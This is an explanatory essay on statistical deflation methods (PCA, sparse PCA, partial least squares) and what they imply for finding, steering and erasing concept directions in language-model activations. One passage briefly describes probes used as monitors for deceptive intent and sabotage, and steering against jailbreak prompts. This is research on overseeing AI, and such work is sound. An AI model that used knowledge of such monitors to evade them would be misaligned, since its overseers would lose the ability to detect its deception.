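# What statistical deflation methods show about isolating concepts in neural activations

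## Concept directions, components and deflation

Deflation finds the components of a data set one at a time, by subtracting each component from the data before searching for the next. It works perfectly in the textbook case, principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many correlated measurements with a few new ones. Researchers now apply the same method to a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They look for a component associated with a concept such as truth, style or deception, then remove it or search for another while ignoring it. Whether deflation still works here depends on how the components are oriented relative to one another.

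### Activations, probes and mean differences

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes an activation, a vector of numbers with several thousand coordinates in a model of around ten billion parameters. An activation with d coordinates is a point in d-dimensional space, and this point can move when the text changes from false to true or from cold to warm. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts that people would recognise correspond to directions in this space. A concept direction is a vector along which activations vary with a concept.

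The simplest way to find a concept direction is to compare average activations. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, took 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as warmth and coldness, and had language models write 1,000 stories for each side, matched in setup, genre and language. They averaged a model's activations over the stories on each side and subtracted one average from the other to get the mean-difference direction.

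The other common way to find a concept direction is to train a probe, a linear classifier with one weight per coordinate. The probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation by its weight and adds up the products to get a score. A high score means that the concept is probably present. Training finds the weights that best separate labelled examples. These weights also form a vector in activation space, so they are a second candidate for the concept direction.

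Detecting a concept takes fewer stories than determining its direction precisely. With eight stories with the concept and eight without, the vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues gave a story with the concept a higher score than a story without it in 81 to 93 percent of comparisons (medians across concepts in three models). But two vectors built from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Vectors built from separate halves of the full story set had a cosine of 0.99.

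Much of the interest in finding concepts in activations comes from safety. Probing began as a way to diagnose what a network encodes and where, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes its later use as a live monitor for misuse and deceptive intent. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes for sabotage beat every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, at a fraction of the cost, though false positives may still be a problem in deployment. Concept directions are also used for steering, where a vector is added to the activations while the model runs. Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B along safety-related directions while it answered harmful requests with a jailbreak suffix. The average harmfulness score fell from 0.53 to 0.08, compared with 0.38 for random directions of the same strength. Removing a concept can also be useful, for instance to keep a classifier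 that guesses professions from short biographies from relying on gender. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) examine how completely gender can be removed from the activations behind such a classifier.

### A two-coordinate example

An activation with two coordinates is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Let z be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, with equal chance. Let n be a score for style, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of z. The activation is

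x = (n + z, n).

Style enters both coordinates and truth only the first. Another way to write this is x = z·(1, 0) + n·(1, 1).

True statements have the average activation (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0). The difference is (2, 0), so the mean-difference direction is (1, 0). This direction gives the score n + z, whose sign identifies truth correctly only 84 percent of the time because the style term n sometimes outweighs the truth term z. The best probe is (1, −1), which removes the style term and gives the score (n + z) − n = z, so it is correct every time.

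The probe puts as much weight on the second coordinate as on the first, although the second contains nothing about truth, because that weight cancels style. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) introduced this example for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, with a heartbeat in the role of n. One channel picks up the brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. They worried that a surgeon might read large classifier weights as a map of where a brain function is located and cut in the wrong place.

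So a component involves two vectors. The weight vector is used to compute the score from the data, and the loading is the pattern in which the score shows up across the coordinates. For truth, the weight vector is (1, −1) and the loading is (1, 0). For style, the weight vector is (0, 1) and the loading is (1, 1). Each weight vector is orthogonal to the *other* component's loading (the products of their coordinates sum to zero), so the other component doesn't affect the score.

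Haufe and colleagues also give the rule that multiplying a weight vector by the covariance matrix C produces its loading, up to scale. The matrix contains the variance of each coordinate, which measures how widely it spreads around its average, and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Here the first coordinate has variance 2 (1 from style, 1 from truth), the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1, so C, written row by row, is (2 1; 1 1). For the truth probe, C(1, −1) = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), which is the mean-difference direction again.

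Real activations show the same gap. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the weight vector, loading and mean difference for 150 probes across 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The loading and the mean difference were nearly identical in direction, with a median cosine of 0.99. Each probe's weight vector was typically far from its loading, with median cosines of 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other.

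The gap matters in practice because "concept direction" has two meanings. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes a direction that sorts activations into two classes from a direction along which one must move an activation to change its class. For example, adding (2, 0) to a false statement, (n − 1, n), gives (n + 1, n), a true statement in the same style. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (n, n − 1), which the probe also classifies as true, but the style score drops from n to n − 1.

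Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the trade-off with a family of directions that runs from the probe to the mean difference. They multiplied the mean difference by the inverse of W + λI, where W is the covariance within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the experimenter chooses. In the two-coordinate example, this gives (1 + λ, −1), which approaches the best probe as λ approaches 0 and turns toward (1, 0) as λ grows. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best probes ranked a random example with the concept above a random one without it 96 to 98 percent of the time, while the mean difference did so 60 to 89 percent of the time. Steering worked best nearer the mean difference in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's answers 21 to 64 percent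 as much as the mean difference did when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference.

### Reading, removing and measuring a share

"Isolating" a concept can mean at least three different things, and success at one doesn't guarantee the others.

Reading a concept requires a score that tracks it. In the example, the probe (1, −1) tracks the concept perfectly. The natural test of a probe is its accuracy on new data.

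Removing a concept means changing the activations so that the concept can no longer be read from them, preferably without affecting anything else. Naowarat and colleagues test for both by training new classifiers on what remains after removal. They call surviving information about the concept leakage, and damage to another concept interference. In BERT, an older language model, they compared the gender direction from an ordinary logistic-regression classifier with the one from LEACE, a method built for erasure. Gender could be read equally well from either direction. But a new classifier could still find plenty of gender information after the logistic-regression direction was removed, and almost none after the LEACE direction was removed. Because the activations carried gender redundantly, removing a direction that was good for reading gender did not remove most of the information about it.

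The share of a representation attributed to a concept depends heavily on the direction used to measure it. In the example, the total variance is 3 and truth contributes 1, or a third. The variance along the mean-difference direction is 2, which would put truth's share at two thirds. This is too high because half of that variance comes from style. The variance along the best probe (scaled to length 1) is 0.5, which would put truth's share at a sixth.

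The same difficulty arises in large models, which have more coordinates. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) takes translation vectors, the differences between language versions of the same maths problem, and measures what fraction of their squared length falls inside a ten-dimensional "language" subspace. The paper builds this subspace in two ways. On one multilingual test set, at the layers where the fraction was lowest, the resulting subspaces captured between 24 and 46 percent. But a subspace built without language labels, from the directions of largest overall variance, also captured a substantial fraction. A high fraction can therefore arise simply because the subspace lies where activations vary a lot anyway.

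### Why deflation is exact in PCA

PCA doesn't use labels. Its first component is the unit vector whose score has the largest variance across the data. Each later component is the unit vector whose score has the largest variance among those orthogonal to all earlier components. These components are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C, which scales them without turning them, so Cv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the score along v.

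Eigenvectors u and v of C with different eigenvalues μ and λ are orthogonal. Because C is symmetric, u·Cv equals both λ(u·v) and μ(u·v), which is possible for different λ and μ only if u·v = 0. The covariance of the two scores is u·Cv, which is then also zero, so PCA components have uncorrelated scores as well as orthogonal directions. The truth and style probes of the example, (1, −1) and (0, 1), have independent scores, but their vectors meet at an angle of 135 degrees.

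Subtraction works through projection. The projection of a point onto a unit vector v is the point's score times v, and taking it away leaves the part of the point orthogonal to v. For an eigenvector, this has the same effect on the covariance matrix as Hotelling's deflation, which replaces C by C − λvvᵀ, where vvᵀ is the matrix that projects onto v. Mackey, in *Deflation Methods for Sparse PCA*, proves as Proposition 2.1 that this step sets the eigenvalue of v to zero and leaves every other eigenvector and eigenvalue as it was. The proof takes two lines:

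- Applied to v itself, the new matrix gives Cv − λv(v·v) = λv − λv = 0.
- Applied to another eigenvector u with eigenvalue μ, it gives Cu − λv(v·u) = μu − 0 = μu, because v and u are orthogonal.

The largest eigenvalue left over therefore belongs to the next component, which the second round finds undisturbed. Since the proof works for any eigenvector, the order of removal makes no difference, and a joint search for all components would return the same set. (If two eigenvalues are equal, PCA cannot single out directions within the plane they share, but that ambiguity is there from the start.)

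In the example the eigenvalues are 2.618 and 0.382, with eigenvectors of about (0.85, 0.53) and (0.53, −0.85). Subtracting the first component from (2 1; 1 1) leaves roughly (0.11 −0.17; −0.17 0.28), whose eigenvalues are 0 and 0.382. The arithmetic is exact, but neither component is truth or style:

| Direction, scaled to length 1 | Score | Variance of the score | Correct guesses of z from its sign |
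|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.85z + 1.38n | 2.618 | 73% |
| Second principal component | 0.53z − 0.32n | 0.382 | 95% |
| Mean difference | z + n | 2 | 84% |
| Best probe | 0.71z | 0.5 | 100% |

The first component accounts for 87 percent of the variance and mostly reflects style. An analyst who kept only that component and discarded the rest as noise would lose the better predictor of truth.

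For an eigenvector v, the weight vector and the loading point in the same direction, because the loading is C times the weight vector and Cv points along v. (Papers on PCA often use "loading" for both, which is harmless there.) Removing the vector used to compute the score therefore also removes the pattern in the data that goes with the score. Concept directions lack this property. In the example, C turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and (1, 0) into (2, 1). The median cosines between the 150 real probes and their loadings are 0.30 and 0.23, compared with 1 for an eigenvector.

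Concept directions are also not orthogonal to one another. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model probably represents many more concepts than that. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks fit in the extra concepts by letting the directions overlap.

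Measured overlaps between concepts vary widely. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine of 0.943 between the directions for warmth and empathy, against a median of 0.163 between warmth and the other 1,035 concepts. They checked that such close neighbours were distinct directions and not noisy copies of one. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) uses a twenty-dimensional subspace for each concept, in five models, and directly measures how much of one concept remains after another is removed. Removing the political-leaning subspace left 82 to 97 percent of the squared length of the sentiment or depression axes. Removing sentiment from depression, or the reverse, left 67 to 78 percent.

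Some of this overlap depends on which vectors one compares. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that two different features can have loadings in almost the same direction and that a feature's own loading and probe can be almost orthogonal, unless one keeps the lengths of both close to 1. Whichever vectors one compares, the two-line proof no longer applies, because it requires an eigenvector of C and neighbours orthogonal to it. Mackey uses this same matrix, (2 1; 1 1), and vector, (1, 0), to show that Hotelling's formula fails without these conditions.

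## Three ways to subtract a component

Statisticians met the same difficulty in sparse PCA, a version of PCA in which each component may use only a few coordinates. An ordinary component usually gives some weight to every coordinate, which makes it harder to interpret than one with only four non-zero weights. But *Sparse PCA With Multiple Components* (Cory-Wright and Pauphilet, 2022) explains that a sparse component is no longer an eigenvector, so components found one after another need not be orthogonal or form the best possible set. Many researchers kept using Hotelling's deflation anyway. In 2008, Mackey analyzed how this affects the covariance matrix and proposed alternatives, including two other subtractions that still give sensible results when the vector is not an eigenvector.

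### The formulas

Let C be the covariance matrix and v a vector of length 1. The score of a data point x is v·x, and the variance of this score is s = vᵀCv. Each method replaces C with a new matrix:

| Method | New matrix | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Hotelling's deflation | C − s·vvᵀ | The variance of the score |
| Projection deflation | (I − vvᵀ)C(I − vvᵀ) | The variance of the score and its covariance with every other direction |
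| Schur complement deflation | C − CvvᵀC/s | All of that, plus everything in the other directions that the score predicts linearly |

The difference is easiest to see after rotating the coordinates so that v is the first axis. The matrix then has s in its top left corner. The rest of the first row and column holds c, the covariances between the score and the other coordinates, and the remaining block D holds the covariances among those coordinates. Hotelling's deflation sets s to zero and leaves c and D unchanged. Projection sets both s and c to zero. Schur complement deflation sets s and c to zero and replaces D with D − ccᵀ/s.

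If v is an eigenvector of C, Cv points along v, so the score has no covariance with any orthogonal direction and c is zero. All three methods then change only s and give the same matrix. Schur complement deflation divides by s, so it also requires s to be above zero. For any other vector, c is not zero and the three results differ.

Projection and Schur complement deflation also correspond to edits of the data. If the data are centred on zero, projection replaces each point x with x − v(v·x), and Schur complement deflation replaces it with x − (Cv/s)(v·x). By the rule of Haufe and colleagues, Cv is the loading for the weight vector v. So projection subtracts the score v·x times the weight vector, while Schur complement deflation subtracts the score times the loading. Mackey first derives the Schur formula for normally distributed data as the variance that remains once the score is known,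 then shows that the same subtraction works for any data. Hotelling's deflation has no matching edit in general, because its result may not be a covariance matrix.

### One step by hand

Mackey's matrix (2 1; 1 1) and vector (1, 0) are those of the truth-and-style example, so the score is n + z, with s = 2, c = 1 and D = 1. The three methods give:

- Hotelling: (0 1; 1 1)
- Projection: (0 0; 0 1)
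- Schur complement: (0 0; 0 ½)

Hotelling's result cannot be a covariance matrix. It gives the first coordinate a variance of 0 but a covariance of 1 with the second coordinate, and a constant has zero covariance with everything. One of its eigenvalues, 1.618 and −0.618, is also negative, which is impossible because each eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is a variance. Most iterative methods for sparse PCA assume in every round that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

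The removed vector can also reappear in a later component. The eigenvector for 1.618 is about (0.53, 0.85), so an ordinary PCA step would next choose a component with a weight of 0.53 on the first coordinate, which the previous step was meant to remove. After projection or Schur complement deflation, the only component left is (0, 1).

Those two methods leave different amounts in the second coordinate. Projection leaves it equal to n, which has a correlation of 0.71 with the removed score n + z. Schur complement deflation subtracts the best linear prediction of n given the score. That prediction is half the score, because n and the score have covariance 1 and the score has variance 2. The remainder is n − (n + z)/2 = (n − z)/2, which has variance ½ and no correlation with n + z.

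### Guarantees over several rounds

Mackey compares five methods on four properties. Two are "orthogonalized" versions, which remove from each new vector its part along the earlier ones (the Gram–Schmidt procedure) and then deflate with the remainder.

| Method | Score has zero variance | Score has zero covariance with everything | No negative eigenvalues | Vector stays removed in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
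| Hotelling | Yes | No | No | No |
| Projection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Schur complement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orthogonalized Hotelling | Yes | No | No | No |
| Orthogonalized projection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Projection fails only the last test, because projecting out a second vector that is not orthogonal to the first can bring part of the first one back. Orthogonalizing the vectors prevents this. *Spatial Kernel Restricted Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026), which looks for spatial patterns shared between cell types, avoids the problem by using projection deflation with orthogonal directions. Schur complement deflation does not have this problem, because once a vector has zero covariance with everything, later Schur steps cannot bring it back. Mackey proves that orthogonalizing makes no difference to the Schur result.

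*Sparse Correspondence Analysis for Contingency Tables* (2020) points out that no method can give sparse components both the orthogonal vectors and the uncorrelated scores that PCA provides. Camacho et al. (2021) warn that a deflation method that works in PCA may fail in sparse PCA, where a poor subtraction can produce artefacts in later components.

Mackey's last proposal, generalized deflation, changes the search as well as the subtraction. Suppose a candidate v overlaps with components already found. Only q, the part of v orthogonal to all of them, can explain anything new. The usual search fixes the length of v at 1, so a candidate that overlaps with earlier components is at a disadvantage even if its new part explains a lot. Generalized deflation fixes the length of q instead. Each round has four steps:

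1. Among vectors with few enough non-zero weights, find the v whose new part q has length 1 and the largest variance.
2. Compute q by subtracting from v its projection onto the span of the earlier components.
3. Apply projection deflation to the current matrix, using q.
4. Rescale v to length 1 and store it as the new component.

Because each q is orthogonal to all earlier ones, this method has all four properties in the table.

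### Tests on real data

Mackey tested the methods on the pit-props data, a standard benchmark with 13 measurements, such as length, diameter and moisture, of 180 timber props. Each method extracted six components with at most four non-zero weights each. Finding the best sparse vector exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Mackey ran each deflation method with two approximate search algorithms, DCPCA and GSLDA. Mackey also extracted eight components from data on the activity of 21 genes in 5,759 cell nuclei from fruit-fly embryos.

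| Method | Pit props, DCPCA | Pit props, GSLDA | Gene expression, GSLDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotelling | 73.4% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Orthogonalized Hotelling | 63.2% | 71.9% | 75.9% |
| Projection | 77.8% | 81.2% | 76.8% |
| Orthogonalized projection | 77.2% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| Schur complement | 79.3% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| Generalized | 78.9% | 82.2% | 79.6% |

Each percentage is the share of total variance that all the components explain together. Six ordinary principal components explain 87 percent of the variance in the pit-props data.

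The two Hotelling methods came last in all three runs. In the DCPCA run, every method started with the same component, which explained 22.6 percent of the variance. The first three components together explained 46.8 percent with Hotelling's deflation and 53.4 percent with Schur complement deflation. The order of the other three methods was less stable. Schur complement deflation led with DCPCA but fell behind both projection methods with GSLDA, and on the gene data the three were within half a percentage point of one another. These two data sets are enough to show that Hotelling's deflation is a poor default, but we would need more to choose between projection and Schur complement deflation.

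These percentages depend on how one counts overlap between components. Ma (2011), in *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, notes that adding up the variance along each vector overstates the total when the vectors are not orthogonal. In the truth-and-style example, the variance is 2 along truth's loading and 2.5 along style's (scaled to length 1), which adds up to 4.5, although the data's total variance is only 3. Mackey avoids this by counting only the variance each new component adds, and Ma uses a similar correction. By Ma's count, six pit-props components extracted with Schur complement deflation explained 74.3 percent of the variance, compared with 73.3 percent for a rival method that estimated all six jointly with the same number of non-zero weights.

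Weylandt (2019), in *Multi-Rank Sparse and Functional PCA*, found larger gaps between the methods in simulated data with three known components. When the true components were orthogonal, three rounds of deflation explained 35.6 percent of the variance with projection, 37.1 percent with Schur complement deflation and 26.8 percent with Hotelling's. When they overlapped, the figures were 34.2 percent for projection, 46.5 percent for Schur complement deflation and 16.2 percent for Hotelling's. Joint estimation explained the most, at 50.9 percent.

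Part of the Schur method's lead is probably due to its removing more variance with the same vector. The gap was already there after one component (19.7 percent for projection, 29.8 percent for Schur complement deflation), when both methods had started from the same data and differed only in what they subtracted. In the two-coordinate example, projecting out (1, 0) lowers the total variance from 3 to 1, while Schur complement deflation with the same vector lowers it to 0.5. The Schur method removes more because it also subtracts the variance that the score predicts in other directions, whether or not that variance belongs to the intended component.

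### When the vector is slightly wrong

Even in ordinary PCA, a computer finds only approximate eigenvectors. Liao, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *On the Error-Propagation of Inexact Hotelling's Deflation for Principal Component Analysis*, derive an upper bound on the resulting error. In this bound, each further round multiplies the contribution of earlier errors by 3 + 2λ/g, where λ is that round's eigenvalue and g is its distance from the next one. If g is a tenth of λ, the factor is 23. If the eigenvalues fall slowly (1, ½, ⅓ and so on), the bound grows almost as fast as a factorial. This is a worst case, and they prove a bound that grows only exponentially for power iteration, a common way to compute eigenvectors.

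*Black-Box k-to-1-PCA Reductions* (2024) gives more reassuring results for deflation with approximate components. It shows that deflation loses no accuracy when the goal is to capture as much variance as possible, but matches the true leading eigenvectors only under certain conditions. Looking for a particular concept direction is closer to matching eigenvectors than to capturing variance.

Deflation is even more fragile when the components are sparse. In *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model*, Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) construct a covariance matrix whose two leading eigenvectors use only the first two coordinates. They then project out a vector that is almost exactly the leading eigenvector but puts a small weight on a third coordinate. The top eigenvector of what remains has non-zero weights on every coordinate, however many there are, because the first component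 is so strong that the small part the projection misses has as much variance as the second component. The example is artificial, but it rules out a general proof that projecting out nearly correct sparse vectors leaves another sparse problem. Kumar and colleagues know of no theoretical guarantee for deflation in sparse PCA at this level of generality.

### Subtracting from activations

Interpretability researchers commonly use projection, often under another name. Directional ablation, which *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) credits to Arditi and colleagues, scales the mean difference to a unit vector r and replaces each activation x with x − r(r·x). This is the data form of projection deflation. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) removes several vectors at once by applying Gram–Schmidt and then projecting out their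 span, which amounts to orthogonalized projection.

The formula guarantees that the score along r is zero afterwards, but not that the concept has been removed. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), projecting out a concept direction generally reduced the separation between activations with and without the concept. For most concepts in two older models, gpt2 and gpt2-medium, it did not reduce the separation and often increased it.

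Whether projection or Schur complement deflation removes a concept depends on which kind of vector one gives it. In the truth-and-style example, each method removes truth completely with one vector and fails with the other:

| Vector | Subtraction | Activation afterwards | Best linear guess of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (1, 0) | Projection | (0, n) | 50% (chance) |
| Mean difference (1, 0) | Schur complement | (0, (n − z)/2) | 84% |
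| Best probe (1, −1) | Projection | (n + z/2, n + z/2) | 69% |
| Best probe (1, −1) | Schur complement | (n, n) | 50% (chance) |

Projecting out the mean difference works because (1, 0) is truth's loading, the direction in which truth moves the activation, but it also removes style from the first coordinate. Projecting out the probe leaves half of truth's effect in each coordinate because the probe's weight vector is not truth's loading. Schur complement deflation handles the probe correctly because it computes the loading from the covariance matrix. It subtracts exactly z·(1, 0), so style stays intact in both coordinates.

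The error from projecting out a probe could be large in real models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports median cosines between probes and their loadings at which projection would leave 95 percent of the loading's length in one model and 97 percent in the other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* allows for a probe that is almost orthogonal to its loading, in which case projection would barely change the loading. This is consistent with Naowarat and colleagues' finding that BERT still contained gender information after they removed an ordinary classifier's direction.

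Projection removes the component along one axis but can leave the other coordinates correlated with the removed score. Schur complement deflation also removes that correlation, but its result depends on how well the score measures the concept. When the score comes from the mean difference, it is n + z, a mixture of style and truth. Making the second coordinate uncorrelated with this mixture adds information about truth to a coordinate that had none, and a new probe can read it there 84 percent of the time. LEACE avoids the problem by removing correlation with the concept's label instead of with an estimated score.

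## Deflation guided by a label: partial least squares

LEACE uses the label to choose what to remove, and chemists have used labels to guide deflation since the early 1980s. Their method, partial least squares (PLS), predicts something slow to measure, such as the gluten content of wheat, from something quick to measure, such as the wheat's near-infrared spectrum. A spectrum has hundreds of closely correlated readings, and if a laboratory has fewer samples than readings, ordinary regression has no unique solution. Researchers who fit probes to activations face the same problem. Sadeghi and Becker point out that their covariance matrix has several thousand rows but comes from fewer examples, so it has no inverse. PLS doesn't need the inverse because it predicts from a few components, which it finds by deflation.

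### The NIPALS algorithm

The standard PLS algorithm is NIPALS (nonlinear iterative partial least squares). Let X be the data, with one row per sample, and y the column of measured values or labels, both centred on zero. In the simplified version given by Ergon (2009), in *Re-interpretation of NIPALS results solves PLSR inconsistency problem*, each round finds and subtracts one component:

1. Weight: compute w = Xᵀy and scale it to length 1.
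2. Score: compute t = Xw.
3. Loading: compute p = Xᵀt/(tᵀt), which contains the slope of each coordinate against the score.
4. Subtraction: replace X with X − tpᵀ.

The next round repeats these steps on the new X. Regressing y on all the scores then gives the prediction.

Among all vectors of length 1, w gives the score with the largest covariance with y. Covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so PLS selects for a score that has both a strong correlation with y and a high variance. PCA maximizes only the variance.

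The subtraction is Schur complement deflation. With N samples, Xᵀt equals N·Cw and tᵀt equals N·s, where s is the variance of the score. The loading is therefore p = Cw/s, and step 4 replaces each data point x with x − (Cw/s)(w·x).

With a yes/no label, the first weight vector w is the mean-difference direction. If y is 1 for a share π of the samples and 0 for the rest, the covariance of each coordinate with y is π(1 − π) times the difference between that coordinate's averages in the two groups. The factor π(1 − π) is the same for every coordinate, so it doesn't affect the direction of w.

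In the truth-and-style example, with z as the label, two rounds give:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data before the round | (n + z, n) | (0, (n − z)/2) |
| Weight | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Score | n + z | (z − n)/2 |
| Loading | (1, ½) | (0, −1) |
| Prediction of z so far | (n + z)/2 | z |

The first subtraction puts information about truth into the second coordinate. That information is a problem for erasure, but PLS uses it. Adding the second score to half of the first cancels the style term and leaves exactly z. In the original coordinates, the finished predictor is (1, −1), the best probe.

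So PLS starts at the mean difference Δ and moves toward the best probe as it adds components. Sadeghi and Becker's family of directions connects the same two endpoints. After K rounds, PLS has the best least-squares predictor that is a linear combination of Δ, CΔ, …, Cᴷ⁻¹Δ. In the example, (1, 0) and C(1, 0) = (2, 1) span the plane, so two rounds are enough. The number of rounds a larger problem needs depends on C's eigenvalues. Del Val, Berrendero and Suárez (2023) find that PLS comes close to the full least-squares solution when the eigenvalues form a few tight clusters, while regression on principal components does best when a few eigenvalues dominate.

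### Three versions with the same predictions

In NIPALS, the weight vectors are orthogonal and the scores are uncorrelated. The loadings, unlike those of PCA, are generally not orthogonal. In the example, the dot product of the two loadings is −½.

Wold and Martens each originated a version of PLS. According to Ergon, Wold's version has uncorrelated scores and non-orthogonal loadings, while Martens's has correlated scores and orthogonal loadings. Martens's version uses the NIPALS weight vectors as loadings and applies them to the original data instead of the deflated data.

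*Computational performance and cross-validation error precision of five PLS algorithms* (Martins, Teófilo and Ferreira, 2010) describes a third version, SIMPLS, which deflates only the vector Xᵀy and leaves the data unchanged. SIMPLS removes the part of Xᵀy that lies in the span of the earlier loadings. The remainder is the next weight vector, which applies directly to the original data. In the example, removing the part of (1, 0) along the first loading leaves a vector proportional to (1, −2). Its score is (n + z) − 2n = z − n, the same as the second NIPALS score up to scale.

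| Version | Second weight vector | Second score | Weights orthogonal | Scores uncorrelated | Data left after one component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPALS | (0, −1) on deflated data | (z − n)/2 | Yes | Yes | (0, (n − z)/2) |
| SIMPLS | (1, −2) on original data | z − n | No | Yes | (0, (n − z)/2) |
| Martens | (0, −1) on original data | −n | Yes | No | (0, n) |

With a single y, all three give the same predictions in theory. Martins and colleagues compared five PLS algorithms, including NIPALS and SIMPLS, on simulated and real data and found similar cross-validation errors. The results differed in some cases with many components, especially for SIMPLS.

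PLS can also deflate y instead of X. *The Collinearity Problem in Linear Regression* (Wold, Ruhe and colleagues, 1984) replaces y with the part of it that earlier components fail to predict. The next weight vector is the same either way because (X − tpᵀ)ᵀy = Xᵀ(y − tq), where q is the slope of y against t. In the example, the unpredicted part of truth after one round is z − (n + z)/2 = (z − n)/2. Its covariances with the two original coordinates are 0 and −½, which again give the weight vector (0, −1). PLS can therefore keep searching for better predictors without altering the activations.

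### Reading a concept and finding its pattern

The finished predictor is (1, −1), but truth's pattern in the data is (1, 0). They differ because the predictor also has to cancel style. The largest weight can be one that only cancels noise. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in the first coordinate, yet the best classifier has weights of (1, 2). The second coordinate has almost no correlation with the label (0.04), but using it to cancel noise raises the correlation from 0.83 to 0.92.

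The pattern of the best linear probe always points along the mean difference, Δ. Sadeghi and Becker derive this by splitting the covariance matrix C into W, the covariance within each class, and π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ, the covariance between classes. The best probe is W⁻¹Δ, and multiplying it by C gives Δ plus a multiple of Δ, so the result points along Δ whatever W is. This explains why the loadings and mean differences of the 150 real probes nearly coincided. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* accordingly builds its directions for changing a model's answers from class averages rather than probe weights.

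A NIPALS loading, by contrast, is the pattern of one component's score, which can mix several concepts. The first loading in the example, (1, ½), lies between truth's pattern (1, 0) and style's (1, 1) because the score n + z contains both. To get truth's pattern, an analyst should multiply the finished predictor by C instead of using the first loading. Haufe and colleagues add that a pattern is no more reliable than the decomposition that produced it.

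Factory engineers plot scores and loadings together to see which variables caused a deviation, but *PLS score-loading correspondence and a bi-orthogonal factorization* (2002) shows that the two do not correspond directly in Wold's version of PLS.

Probes for language models can also have nearly orthogonal weights while their mean differences overlap. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) examines six aspects of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, the probes' weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.05, but one principal component accounted for 96.1 percent of the variation in the mean differences. The paper attributes this component to a shared signal that someone has modified the prompt, and argues that the probes detect distinctions that are not visible in the mean differences. That may be right,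 but the low cosines are weak evidence for it because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal.

Weight vectors and patterns also need different rules for transfer between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of three models. To transfer a steering direction, they multiplied it by the map from the source model to the target model, but they multiplied a probe by the transpose of the reverse map. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. In 11 of 12 model pairs, the transferred mean difference kept a smaller share of its steering effect.

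### The dispute over residuals

The versions of PLS make the same predictions but leave different residuals (the data that remain after the last subtraction). Chemists use residuals to find outliers, since a sample with a large residual doesn't fit the model.

Pell, Ramos and Manne (2007), in *The model space in partial least squares regression*, argued that NIPALS is inconsistent because it uses one space for prediction and another for reconstructing the data. In the example with one component, the predictor lies along the weight vector (1, 0), but the reconstructed data lie along the loading (1, ½). SIMPLS has the same mismatch, but Martens's version does not. The mismatch is generally larger when the model keeps fewer components. Pell and colleagues showed with a numerical example that it matters for detecting outliers.

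Defenders of NIPALS made two replies. *The PLS model space revisited* (2009) argues that the scores, coefficients and residuals all come from a single model with hidden variables, and that the critics had assumed a different model. Bro and Eldén (2009), in *PLS works*, defended the NIPALS residuals because they are uncorrelated with the scores used for prediction. The proposed replacements are correlated with those scores, so they can be large because of variation the model has already used. In the example, Martens's version leaves n in the second coordinate, and n is correlated with the score n + z.

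Manne, Pell and Ramos (2009), in *The PLS model space*, answered that NIPALS cannot recover its own decomposition from data it has already decomposed. In the example, the reconstructed data after one component are (n + z)·(1, ½), and running NIPALS on them gives a weight vector of about (0.89, 0.45) instead of the original (1, 0). Running it on Martens's reconstruction, (n + z)·(1, 0), gives (1, 0) again.

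Ergon accepted the criticism but thought that replacing commercial NIPALS software would be an overreaction. Subtracting the loading only prepares for the next component, so the last round doesn't need it. Ergon's re-interpretation instead subtracts the last score times its weight vector. The predictions stay the same and the residual now matches Martens's, but it is correlated with the last score.

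Wold's version uses Schur complement deflation, and Martens's uses projection. The subtracted part can lie along w and still leave a residual that is uncorrelated with the score only when w is an eigenvector of C. Each side was therefore right about the property it cared about, and Ergon concluded that the best choice may depend on the application.

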